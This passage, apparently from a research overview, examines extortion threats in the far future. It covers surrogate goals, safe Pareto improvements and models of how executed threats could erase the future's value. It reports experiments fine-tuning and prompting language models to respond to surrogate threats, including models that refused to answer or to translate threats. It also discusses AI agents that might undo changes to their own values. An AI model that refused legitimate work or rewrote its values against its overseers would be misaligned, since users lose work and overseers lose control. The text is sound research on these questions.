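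Some threateners would insist on the original target. A spiteful Alice who enjoyed hurting Bob would get nothing from making a sphere, so surrogate goals help mainly against threateners who see the harm only as a means. A threatener may also want to threaten many people at once. If fifty people care about the same animals but each has a different surrogate goal, threatening the animals is still more efficient.

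People with identical concerns could solve this problem by sharing one surrogate goal. But if their concerns only partly overlap, some would use their resources to prevent threats that would otherwise have targeted others. Baumann suggests that people with similar goals should adopt similar surrogate goals and that people with different goals should adopt different ones, but admits that this is a hard coordination problem.

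The agent might also undo the change. Once it really hates platinum spheres, it has the same reason to protect itself against sphere threats as Bob had to protect the animals. It could remove the aversion or add another surrogate to shield the first. Yudkowsky considered this a reason to reject the idea. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new values, though he isn't sure this is satisfactory. One reader of his post proposed choosing a surrogate that sometimes occurs naturally and is easy to prevent, so that the agent would have a reason to keep the aversion even if nobody made threats.

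A subtler problem is that Bob may tell his agent to concede less often if he knows that a failed threat will only produce a sphere. Alice would then have no reason to accept the new target. DiGiovanni describes two standards for preventing this. Under the first, an agent bargains as it would have if the other side had declined to take part in the improvement. The second is stricter and requires the agent to bargain as if it had known in advance that the other side would decline. For example, an agent would meet only the first standard if it demanded 60% whether or not the other side took part, but would have demanded 50% had it known in advance that the other side would decline. DiGiovanni is unsure whether the stricter standard is necessary. If it is, Bob should install the surrogate goal before making other commitments, so that an agent with something to lose makes the later decisions.

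DiGiovanni also discusses a gap that Oesterheld found in the case for safe Pareto improvements. Aliceland and Bobbesia both do better with the new game than with the original, but this doesn't show that either should prefer it to every other instruction they could give. Aliceland might do better by ordering its commission always to demand the desert. The results on renegotiation programs are one attempt to close the gap, since they start from any program a player might otherwise have used, rather than from a single default.

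Even a surrogate goal that works perfectly does nothing to stop extortion. In the model of private information, Bob still loses 24.75 per threat in payments, about 71% of what he lost before adopting the surrogate goal, and threateners gain just as much. Baumann accepts this limit and suggests combining surrogate goals with other measures. He also suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for resisting threats is directed at the surrogate goal too.

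DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. Early systems might make crude commitments that rule out such improvements. A developer might also, for good safety reasons, forbid its system to change its values without human approval. The system would then be unable to adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available. He proposes an exception for that case.

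### Tests in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they do to ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner named David that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model had to decide whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario.

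In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore adjusted the basic instructions until the models' responses varied between scenarios and the models were less inclined to give in to pointless threats.

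The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second was to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples of the desired responses. In the third, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responded to the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context hid from the model that the threat was only to burn money, because a model that knew this might give in less often. A variant of the third method used a model fine-tuned to translate.

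They then checked for side effects using 1,216 other scenarios, in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A good method should not change the model's behaviour in these scenarios.

| Method | How closely responses to surrogate threats matched | Approximate change in behaviour without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Much less closely than the others | A little over 5% |
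| Fine-tuning | Most closely | 9% |
| Three steps | Almost as closely as fine-tuning | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Without step-by-step reasoning, the simple prompt changed behaviour in these scenarios by more than 10%. It didn't lower GPT-4's scores on standard tests of ability, but it did lower Claude 3 Opus's, apparently because that model refused to answer more often. The three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. However, GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

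The experiments show that a fairly simple procedure can meet one important condition, that the agent concedes equally often to both kinds of threat. They tested only the victim's side. No threatener chose between burning money and hurting David, so the results don't show that surrogate goals would deflect threats in practice. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real victim might answer a smear campaign with advertisements of his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. All the models were several generations old when the study appeared in April 2026. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

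## How much of the future's value executed threats could remove

Even with laws, surrogate goals and policies of refusal, threateners may carry out some threats. The overall damage to the future depends on how much of its resources they use, how bad the results are, and how much good everyone else does with the rest.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) measures futures on a scale where human extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. Gambles define the values in between. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. The paper calls a future mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5, and a eutopia if it is worth at least 0.9.

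### The calculation

Let *e* be the share of all resources that threateners spend on carrying out threats. Assume for now that each executed threat creates the worst thing those resources could produce. The badness weight, *w*, is the disvalue one unit of resources can create at worst, divided by the value it can create at best. Finally, let *g* be the fraction of the best possible value that the other resources achieve. The total value of the future is then

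*g*(1 − *e*) − *we*.

Each 1% of resources that goes into executed threats lowers the total by *g* + *w* percentage points. The *g* is the good that the resources would otherwise have done, and the *w* is the harm they do instead. The total reaches zero when

*e* = *g*/(*g* + *w*).

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that executed threats take up 1% of all resources. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, the total falls to 0.98 if bads and goods weigh equally. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the good is worth 0.99 and the harm −1, so the total is −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. At that weight, the total reaches zero when threats take up 1/101 of resources, just under 1%. If they took up 2%, the total would be −1.02, about as bad as the best feasible future is good.

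The example assumes that everyone else uses their resources as well as possible, so that *g* is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect a much lower *g*, at least on linear views. They think the very best uses of resources probably achieve far more value per unit than almost any others. Dostoevsky, for example, wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought him. They suspect he was exaggerating, but other minds might be capable of much better experiences than his. A civilisation of free and happy people could therefore achieve far less value than its resources made possible.

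Suppose, for illustration, that the other resources achieve a tenth of their potential. The total then reaches zero when threats take up about 9% of resources if *w* is 1, or about 1% if *w* is 10.

| Fraction of potential achieved by other resources (*g*) | *w* = 1 | *w* = 4 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 4.8% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
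| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

*Share of resources spent on executed worst-case threats at which the future's total value reaches zero.*

Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of 5% to 10% is for the average value of the whole future if humanity survives. It should already include whatever they expect threats to destroy, so the 0.1 is not their estimate of *g*.

Ordinary good and worst-case harm can easily occur together, so comparing them is less unfair than it may seem. Most people don't try to create as much value as possible with each unit of resources, and they may not agree on what that would involve. But Alice has a reason to find the harm that is worst for Bob per unit she uses.

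Resources that victims hand over don't count towards *e*, because threateners use them for something else. Extortion can still lower *g* if it takes resources from people who would have used them well. If *w* is 10, reducing *g* from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the break-even share from about 1% to about 0.5%.

On a linear view, if *g* and *w* stay the same, the expected loss depends only on the average share of resources that threats take up. A one-in-ten chance that threats will take up 10% of resources lowers the future's expected value as much as a certainty that they will take up 1%. So someone who thinks large-scale threats are unlikely could still expect them to remove a lot of value.

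The same arithmetic suggests that preventing executed threats could be worth a large share of a civilisation's resources. With *g* at 1 and *w* at 10, executed threats that use 1% of resources remove 11 percentage points of value, so a civilisation would gain by spending up to 11% of its resources to prevent them all. With *g* at 0.1, the threats would remove slightly more than all the value, so spending almost any share of its resources on prevention would be worthwhile.

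### What determines the badness weight

The badness weight, *w*, combines a moral judgement with a physical fact. If suffering counts five times as much as an equal amount of happiness, and a unit of resources can produce twice as much suffering as happiness, then *w* is 10. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally could still get a high *w* if suffering turned out to be much easier to produce than happiness.

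The physical question is hard to answer from experience. Many people find that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, but evolution may explain this. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds and can rarely gain as much so quickly. Designers of artificial minds would not have to copy that pattern.

According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman introduced the terms "hedonium" and "dolorium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible. Shulman argued that the same amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. Simon Knutsson replies that this leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, which may be fewer for pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the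 worst suffering. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, so there is nothing better than perfect contentment to set against agony.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate, based on draft work, that bads such as suffering should get around 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is correct. If suffering and happiness are equally easy to produce, *w* is also between 4 and 10, and threats would have to take up between 9% and 20% of resources to cancel out an otherwise perfect future. If the other resources achieve only a tenth of their potential, between 1% and 2.4% would be enough.

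Some philosophers take much higher weights seriously. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument that no amount of well-being can make up for suffering beyond a certain depth. The argument rests on roughly two claims. The first is that some number of truly terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. The second is that enough lives that are even slightly bad can outweigh any population of good lives. If both claims are true, that many terrible lives outweigh any population of good lives, however large or happy. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to give up one of the claims or one of the technical principles that connect them.

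In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Magnus Vinding asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and unrelenting suffering of trillions of beings, even if they were a small minority. If the answer is no, *w* has no upper limit and the break-even share is zero. A vast civilisation would probably contain some extreme suffering even without executed threats, so in that case threats might make little difference to whether the future was good or bad, though they could still make it far worse.

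Gambles offer a way to think about *w* without settling these disputes. On a linear view, a future that puts 99% of its resources to the best possible use and 1% to the worst is exactly as good as a 99% chance of the best feasible future and a 1% chance of the worst. Someone who would prefer extinction to that gamble has a *w* above 99, while someone who would accept at most a one-in-eleven chance of the worst future has a *w* of 10.

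If a person is unsure about *w*, the average depends on what she assumes the different moral views agree on. Suppose she thinks that 1 and 100 are equally likely. If both views agree on how good the best future is, the average weight is 50.5. If they instead agree on how bad the worst future is, the second view values happiness only a hundredth as much as the first. The best future is then worth 0.505 on average, compared with −1 for the worst, so *w* is about 2. If threats take up 1% of resources and *g* is 1, the total is 0.485 by the first method and 0.97 by the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it plausible that ordinary utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians, who give happiness no weight, agree on how bad suffering is. This favours the second method, but Moorhouse and MacAskill also call comparisons between moral views "very thorny".

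### How the answer depends on the moral view

The formula assumes linear values, and the total can behave very differently on a bounded view. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views by whether there is a limit to how good the future can be, whether goods and bads are summed together or separately, and whether bads weigh heavily. For each kind of view, they consider whether trade could produce a mostly great future if executed threats took up "a small but meaningful fraction" of resources.

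Suppose a civilisation fills a million star systems, and executed threats take up 1% of them. Suppose also that value is bounded, with *x* flourishing systems worth *x*/(*x* + 1). One flourishing system is then worth half the limit, and a thousand are worth 99.9% of it.

Some bounded views aggregate goods and bads jointly, subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit. If *w* is 1, the 990,000 good systems minus the 10,000 bad ones leave 980,000, which is worth almost exactly 1. The civilisation has far more good than it needs to approach the limit, so the loss barely reduces the future's value. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is likely on such a view.

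If *w* is 100, the bads count as a million systems and outweigh the goods by 10,000. The total is then negative, as it would be on a linear view, because the limit changes the total's size but not its sign. If *w* were 98, the goods would outweigh the bads by 10,000 systems, and the future would be worth 0.9999. In this example, bads therefore have little effect on the total until they weigh about 99 times as much as goods, when their effect becomes enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard such sudden jumps as a reason to doubt joint aggregation, since a tiny change in the balance shouldn't turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia.

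Other bounded views add up goods and bads separately and apply the limit to each total before subtracting. The good systems are again worth almost 1. If the limit on badness is the same size and *w* is 1, the 10,000 bad systems are worth −0.9999, and the total is about zero. Preventing 99% of the executed threats would barely help, because the remaining 100 bad systems would still be worth −0.99. Even a single bad system would be worth −0.5, which would leave the future just short of mostly great.

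Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a larger civilisation, spread across 10²² stars, in which one part in 10²² is bad. That is one star system's worth of bads, enough to stop the future from being mostly great if a single flourishing system would have got more than halfway to the limit. The same proportion of a world's $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent.

If badness has no limit, the separate total in the smaller example is 1 − 10,000, or −9,999. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a view that limits goodness but not badness may be the least implausible kind of bounded view, because a limit on badness has strange consequences. In a world already close to that limit, a view that aggregates separately could recommend adding any amount of suffering to gain a little happiness.

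On unbounded views, threats remove only 2 percentage points in the example if *w* and *g* are both 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill are still uncertain that the future would be mostly great, mainly because *g* may be low and agents with linear values may gain little from trade. If bads weigh heavily, executed threats reduce the total further and may make it negative.

| Moral view | Prospect of a mostly great future | Total value in the example |
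|---|---|---|
| Goodness limited, joint, bads light | Likely | Almost 1 (*w* = 1) |
| Goodness limited, joint, bads heavy | Unlikely | −10,000, if badness has no limit (*w* = 100) |
| Goodness and badness limited, separate | Unlikely, with a total of at most zero | About 0 (*w* = 1) |
| Only goodness limited, separate | Unlikely, with a total probably below zero | −9,999 (*w* = 1) |
| No limits, bads light | Uncertain, and unlikely if trade gains little | 0.98, if *g* = 1 (*w* = 1) |
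| No limits, bads heavy | Unlikely | −0.01, if *g* = 1 (*w* = 100) |

The favourable verdict in the first row is about the likely outcome, which can differ from the expected value. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that threats take up 51% of resources instead of 1%. If badness has no limit, the future would be worth −20,000 in that case, and this small chance would lower the expected value from almost 1 to about −1. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that joint views without a meaningful limit on badness may favour extinction for this kind of reason.

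The bounded views in the table limit the value of the difference humanity makes. A view that instead limited the value of the whole universe would behave almost like a linear one, because the universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations and humanity would affect only a tiny, nearly straight stretch of the curve. But if such a view aggregated goods and bads separately and set no limit on badness, *w* could be enormous, because good things elsewhere would leave very little value for humanity to add.

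Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if nobody carried out such threats, only linear views would still fail to get a mostly great future through trade. They conclude that people should try hard to prevent executed threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice.

### Weaker harms and an unknown share

Executed threats may cause much less harm than the worst case. If they cause a fraction *t* of the worst-case harm, we can replace *w* in the formula with *tw*. With *g* at 0.1 and *w* at 10, threats a tenth as bad as the worst case would have to take up about 9% of resources to bring the total to zero. Threats a hundredth as bad would have to take up half.

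There are several reasons to expect *t* to be below 1. Alice threatens what Bob minds most, and Bob may be wrong about what is worst. If a blasphemous statue would horrify him, she could carry out her threat by building one, without making anyone suffer. She may also threaten only as much harm as she needs to persuade him. The worst experiences seem far worse than most others, so a threat that fell slightly short of them might cause only a small fraction of the possible harm. A successful surrogate goal would bring *t* close to zero. Threats to destroy good things also put less value at risk, because destruction alone can reduce a good future's value to zero but cannot make it negative.

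The largest gap in the calculation is the value of *e*, which Moorhouse and MacAskill assume without estimating. The human record doesn't provide an estimate either, because it covers how many threats governments carried out, not what share of their resources they used to do so.

To calculate *e* from an execution rate, we would also need to know what share of resources it would take to carry out every threat. Suppose that share is 2% of a civilisation's resources, and threateners carry out 45% of threats, measured by resources. Then *e* is 0.9%. With *g* at 0.1 and *w* at 10, the total falls from 0.1 to about 0.009, so threats remove more than 90% of the future's value. With *g* at 1 and *w* at 1, the same threats remove less than 2%.

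## What threats do to optimism based on most agents' goals

People who expect a good future usually start from what future agents will want and infer what those agents would create. They seldom start from the share of resources that threats might use up. MacAskill, Paul Christiano, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz have each published an argument of this kind, and Moorhouse and MacAskill have added one about trade. Threats undermine a different step in each of the four arguments, so a reply that defends one may not help another.

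### Eutopia and anti-eutopia

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares eutopia, his name for a near-best future, with anti-eutopia, a near-worst one. He accepts that anti-eutopia would probably be worse than eutopia would be good. But he thinks eutopia is so much more likely that the future's expected value is still positive. His argument, in chapter 9, runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes create good things simply because they are good.
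2. People very rarely create bad things simply because they are bad.
3. A future near either extreme would almost certainly come about because agents aimed at it.
4. Eutopia is therefore much more likely than anti-eutopia.

Threats are consistent with the first two premises. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 1 is a sadist, 99 want less suffering in the world, and 900 are indifferent. The second premise holds, since only one person would create suffering for its own sake. But any of the 900 might gain by threatening the 99. Perhaps few of them would try, but the rarity of sadists is no reason to think so.

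An optimist who concludes that people will create little suffering on purpose must therefore also argue that people will seldom find suffering useful. That is a claim about bargaining, and studying what people want for its own sake cannot establish it.

MacAskill's narrower conclusion may still hold. A near-worst future would have to devote almost all its resources to creating bad things, but threateners want resources for other purposes, so threats probably don't make anti-eutopia likely. But comparing only the two extremes leaves out mixed futures. A civilisation that put 90% of its resources to the best possible use and 10% into worst-case threats would look far more like eutopia than anti-eutopia, yet it would still be worse than extinction if bads weighed ten times as much as goods.

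Anthis gives other reasons to doubt that good intentions will lead to a good future. Governments and corporations develop their own incentives, which makes it hard for people to carry out their intentions on a large scale. A small mismatch between what people want and what is good could also become enormous once powerful technology is used to pursue what they want. Anthis lists reasons a spacefaring civilisation might have for causing harm, including recreation, forced labour, scientific experiments, threats, revenge, justice, religion and sadism. Only sadism and perhaps revenge necessarily involve wanting someone to suffer for its own sake.

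He also observes that both sides can cite factory farming. Nobody farms chickens to hurt them, so the suffering looks unintended. But people could end it and choose not to, so in another sense they intend it. Threats are less ambiguous, because Alice would cause the animals' suffering deliberately and a painless substitute would not serve her purpose.

### Whether patient people will shape the future

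*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) divides an argument that Christiano published in 2013 into three premises. The first is that people who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it. The second is that their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's, by Christiano's own standards. The third is that the future will be good if people with such values have that much influence. Crawford calls the people who care most about the future longtermists and everyone else shorttermists. Christiano mostly wrote of altruists and egoists, but Crawford thinks the first premise would be much less plausible in those terms.

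Christiano supports the first premise by arguing that "what natural selection selects for is patience". Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how this could work. Most people would rather consume now than later, while impartial altruists have more reason to save, because they can help more people by waiting. The altruists might also choose to have more children. Over enough time, they could come to own most of the world's wealth without coercing or persuading anyone.

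Extortion could cancel this advantage. Suppose altruists start with 1% of all wealth, and their saving makes it grow by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. They would own half of all wealth after about 470 years. But if threateners take 1% of the altruists' wealth each year, it grows by slightly under 2%, and their share never rises. A patient victim has more reason than an impatient one to refuse, since he cares about all the later threats that giving in would attract. Refusing protects his savings, but if Alice has already committed to carrying out her threat, it also leads to the suffering he wanted to prevent.

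Patience is also compatible with almost any goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that patient people may be selfish or devoted to a misguided ideology, and that lasting decisions may come before slow savers can benefit. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. This agent would care a great deal about the distant future, as would a sadist who planned to be cruel for a billion years.

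Crawford's own attack on the second premise concerns fanatics, such as religious extremists and ethnic supremacists, who often care strongly about the future but want something terrible. He models the competition between groups with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Here *x*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which its values spread, and *f̄* is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows when its values spread faster than average.

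In Crawford's example, if longtermists with good values begin as 1% of the population and spread 50% faster each year than shorttermists, they make up about 10% after five years and 60% after ten. If he adds fanatics who begin as only 0.2% but spread 20% faster than the good longtermists, the good longtermists peak at just over 20% and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing. He concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster forever, but thinks it equally implausible that good longtermists would always outpace every such group. Fanatical movements have often grown quickly in frightening times, as Nazism did in the 1930s.

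A group's influence depends on more than its size. Crawford suggests that good longtermists may reason better and cooperate more, while fanatics are readier to seize power, silence critics and ignore moral constraints. He does not discuss extortion, but willingness to use it would fit the same pattern. If we weight each group in his model by its wealth, every payment from Bob to Alice slows the growth of Bob's group and speeds up the growth of Alice's. This can happen even if Alice is not a fanatic, as long as she is less scrupulous than Bob.

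Crawford also questions the other two premises. People who care about the distant future may hesitate to take drastic action because they know how badly it could go and how much their values might change. Someone with short-term aims may act boldly and change the future anyway. His example is Donald Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Even if good longtermists controlled everything, they might fail to build AI systems that shared their values, or succeed and later regret their choice of values.

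Crawford concludes that we are deeply uncertain whether the future will be good, meaning we have no principled way to put a precise probability on it. This conclusion is weaker than pessimism, and it should make us wary of precise forecasts of the damage from threats. He recommends developing better ways to forecast the future's value and looking for actions that would reliably make a bad future less likely.

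### What our descendants will prefer

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreading through space, and add up their welfare. The total is positive if each creature is weighted by its number of neurons, and negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. Since a choice like this can change the sign, they turn to a more general argument about preferences.

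They argue that future agents will have powerful tools for shaping the world, and that many will care about more than their own lives. Judged by what we would want after careful reflection, these agents' goals for the rest of the world will mostly be good or neutral, and the agents are very unlikely to value exactly what we disvalue. Deliberate effort would then produce much more good than bad, so settling space has positive expected value on many moral views.

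Threats weaken this argument by making neutral preferences dangerous. Alice's aims are neutral to Bob, who thinks her projects are worthless but harmless. But she needs resources for them, so she has a motive to threaten him. An agent can therefore do a lot of deliberate harm without having any preference we would call bad.

In a rough estimate of how much suffering future people might relieve elsewhere in the universe, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on their opposite. Suppose a civilisation with 1,000 units of resources spends 40 on altruism, 1 on deliberate malice and 959 on neutral projects. If the agents with neutral projects put 1% of their resources into executed threats, almost 10 more units go into deliberate harm. The ratio of altruism to deliberate harm then falls from 40:1 to less than 4:1, although nobody's ultimate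 aims have changed.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the disvalue in the future plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, and they cite factory farming as a harm that people cause while pursuing something else. Better technology could reduce such side effects by providing cheap substitutes. It would do less to reduce threats, since Alice would welcome a way to create suffering with fewer resources.

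Anthis thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz overlooked many relevant arguments, and he cites a rebuttal by DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni accepts that future agents may be better informed than we are but doubts that this makes the future good. People who value life and expansion would tend to have more descendants and influence, and they might spread suffering along with life. Many people also believe that a really good life requires several things at once, such as happiness, freedom and real relationships. Intense pain can be terrible by itself. If so, future agents could easily miss what is best, while a threatener would have little trouble finding something very bad.

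DiGiovanni also questions how far cooperation will protect future agents. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these agents to become good at cooperating, because compromise usually benefits everyone. DiGiovanni replies that game theory offers several explanations for why rational agents can fail to make deals that would benefit them all. He regards 10:1 as the most optimistic reasonable ratio of altruism to its opposite. He concludes that reducing extinction risk is not reliably good on all plausible moral views, particularly those that give special weight to suffering. He strongly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, partly because this would be uncooperative and could lead to other catastrophes.

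Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make an argument that could apply even if human settlement of space would be bad. If humanity dies out, aliens or some other successor might settle the same region and do something worse. Suppose the probability that others would settle it is *p*, and they would be *x* times as bad as we would. Human survival is then the lesser evil only if *px* is greater than 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that *p* is 30%, in which case the others would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad.

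Threats complicate this comparison. A civilisation in which nobody minded suffering might cause a great deal of it by accident, but its members would have no reason to threaten each other with it. Compassionate settlers would prevent much of this accidental suffering, but their compassion would give threateners something to exploit. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so we can't assume that the more compassionate civilisation would always contain less suffering.

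### Trade between moral views

The argument from moral trade can hold even if most people never try to do what is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that some meaningful minority will come to hold the correct moral view, want to act on it, and be able to bargain with everyone else. This minority might have as little as a millionth of all power, the share about 8,000 people would have today if everyone had equal power. It might still achieve most of what it values through trade, because different groups want different things and superintelligent systems could find good deals and write unbreakable contracts.

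In their most hopeful example, most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar world, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group thinks the result is close to the best possible.

Such deals work best between groups that want different things. Two people who care above all about worship but follow different gods may have little to offer each other, and either might do better by trading with an environmentalist. Threats don't depend on complementary wants, because each worshipper knows what would horrify the other and might find it easy to do.

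Threats weaken the premise that open bargaining improves the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between the gains from trade, as judged by the correct moral view, and how good the world is on that view after trading. Suppose Bob gains 30 from honest deals and then loses 50 when Alice carries out a threat. He is 20 worse off than if he had never met anyone, but counting only the gains from trade would make the outcome look good.

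Even a well-meant purchase can encourage harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention buying a caged bird to set it free. This helps if the seller would have caught the bird anyway, but trappers who expect such customers have a reason to catch more birds. Similarly, a minority that cares about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, but the payments would add to the problem if others began creating miserable minds in the hope of being paid to stop.

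Scruples can also leave people with fewer resources. In the earlier example where Alice and Bob could each prepare to harm the other, Bob ended up with half as much as Alice if only she prepared. The argument from trade relies heavily on people with the correct moral view, so it is especially vulnerable if their scruples make them lose most of their resources before they can use them.

### Replies on the optimists' behalf

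An optimist can argue that executing a threat is wasteful, so capable agents will find ways to avoid it. The disclosure agreements and surrogate goals described in earlier sections support this argument, since they would benefit both sides. But governments dislike waste too, and they still carried out nearly half of the sanctions threats in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample. And if Alice is known to back down whenever following through would be pointless, Bob has no reason to give in to her threats, so she will accept only a solution that preserves her bargaining power.

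What counts as waste also depends on who is bargaining. Anthis includes cooperation among the arguments for a good future, noting that families, nations and even different species benefit from working together. But he adds that many future minds may be small, strange and powerless, with nothing to offer in return for good treatment. Agents who did not care about such minds would not count their suffering as waste.

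Anthis also raises the counterargument to his own concern that threats may work even if they are rarely carried out. He thinks terrorism and long prison sentences are arguably familiar examples of threats, and most people who obey the law never go to prison. But when extortion works this way, the victims give in, and the losses come from what they give up.

| What usually happens | What becomes of the threatened beings | Who gains resources | Arguments in most trouble |
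|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes threats | They are safe | Nobody, by this route | None |
| Victims pay | They are safe | Threateners | Christiano's and the argument from trade |
| Victims refuse and threateners follow through | They suffer | Nobody | MacAskill's, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's, and the argument from trade |

If victims nearly always give in, it may still be right to infer from the small number of sadists that there will be little deliberate suffering. But altruists will then lose the resources they were expected to use to shape the future or trade for a better one. If they refuse in order to keep those resources, they risk more threats being executed. The first row is the only one in which all four arguments are safe, so optimists need a reason to expect that agents will rarely make such threats.

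If most people dislike suffering, they might use majority rule to outlaw threats to create it, since they would greatly outnumber the threateners. But factory farming suggests that mild dislike may not be enough. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals in them each year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because factory farming gives most people cheap meat, whereas a threat would benefit only the threatener. A majority might therefore ban threats even though it tolerates factory farms.

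In the earlier example of 1,000 people, however, the 99 who care about suffering would need another 402 votes for a majority. Some of the 900 indifferent people might support a ban because they fear threats themselves. But they could get most of the protection they want by banning only threats against people and property, which would leave Alice free to mistreat animals. We therefore can't predict how these people would vote just from knowing that hardly anyone is cruel.

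An early agreement might be easier to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the result of bargaining depends on when it takes place and on what would happen if the talks failed. If people divided up future resources now, many might be satisfied with a modest share, because they mainly want things they could soon have enough of. Once they were extremely rich, a modest share might not satisfy whatever desires remained. An early agreement could also come before anyone had a star system's worth of computers to make threats with. Optimists could work towards such an agreement, but the possibility of one is not yet a reason for confidence.

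Anthis suggests that agents might also prevent threats by committing in advance, for instance to norms of non-intervention, under which each group would leave the others alone. Such a norm would help if everyone agreed that hurting animals to pressure Bob was a form of intervention. If the norm covered only what people did on each other's territory, it could instead protect Alice by keeping Bob and any police force out of the place where she had built her machine.

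Finally, someone unsure about all this might argue that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think keeping this option has little value, because the worst futures would probably be ones in which indifferent or malicious agents made the decision. Anthis considers the argument circular because it assumes that future people will choose well. Threats add another problem, since other agents might already have made commitments that even wise and kind descendants could not undo.

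### How MacAskill's estimate changed

MacAskill could be an optimist even when he put the future's expected value, given survival, at under 1% of its potential, because his argument about eutopia and anti-eutopia concerned whether that value was positive, not how large it was. Some arguments about moral convergence and trade later persuaded him to raise the figure to nearly 10%, but he lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely.

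In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill do not isolate the effect of threats on this figure. An estimate of 7% could come from someone who expected 8% without threats and subtracted 1 percentage point for them, or from someone who expected 20% and subtracted 13. Both would assign the future the same value, but the second would expect preventing threats to help much more.

The difference matters for deciding what to work on. For the sake of another argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future would then achieve 10% of its potential on average, which gives an expected value of 8%. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, as would raising the average given survival from 10% to 12.5%. If threats reduce that average by 2.5 percentage points, preventing them all would be worth as much as making survival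 certain. If they reduce it by only a tenth of a point, preventing them would be worth a twenty-fifth as much.
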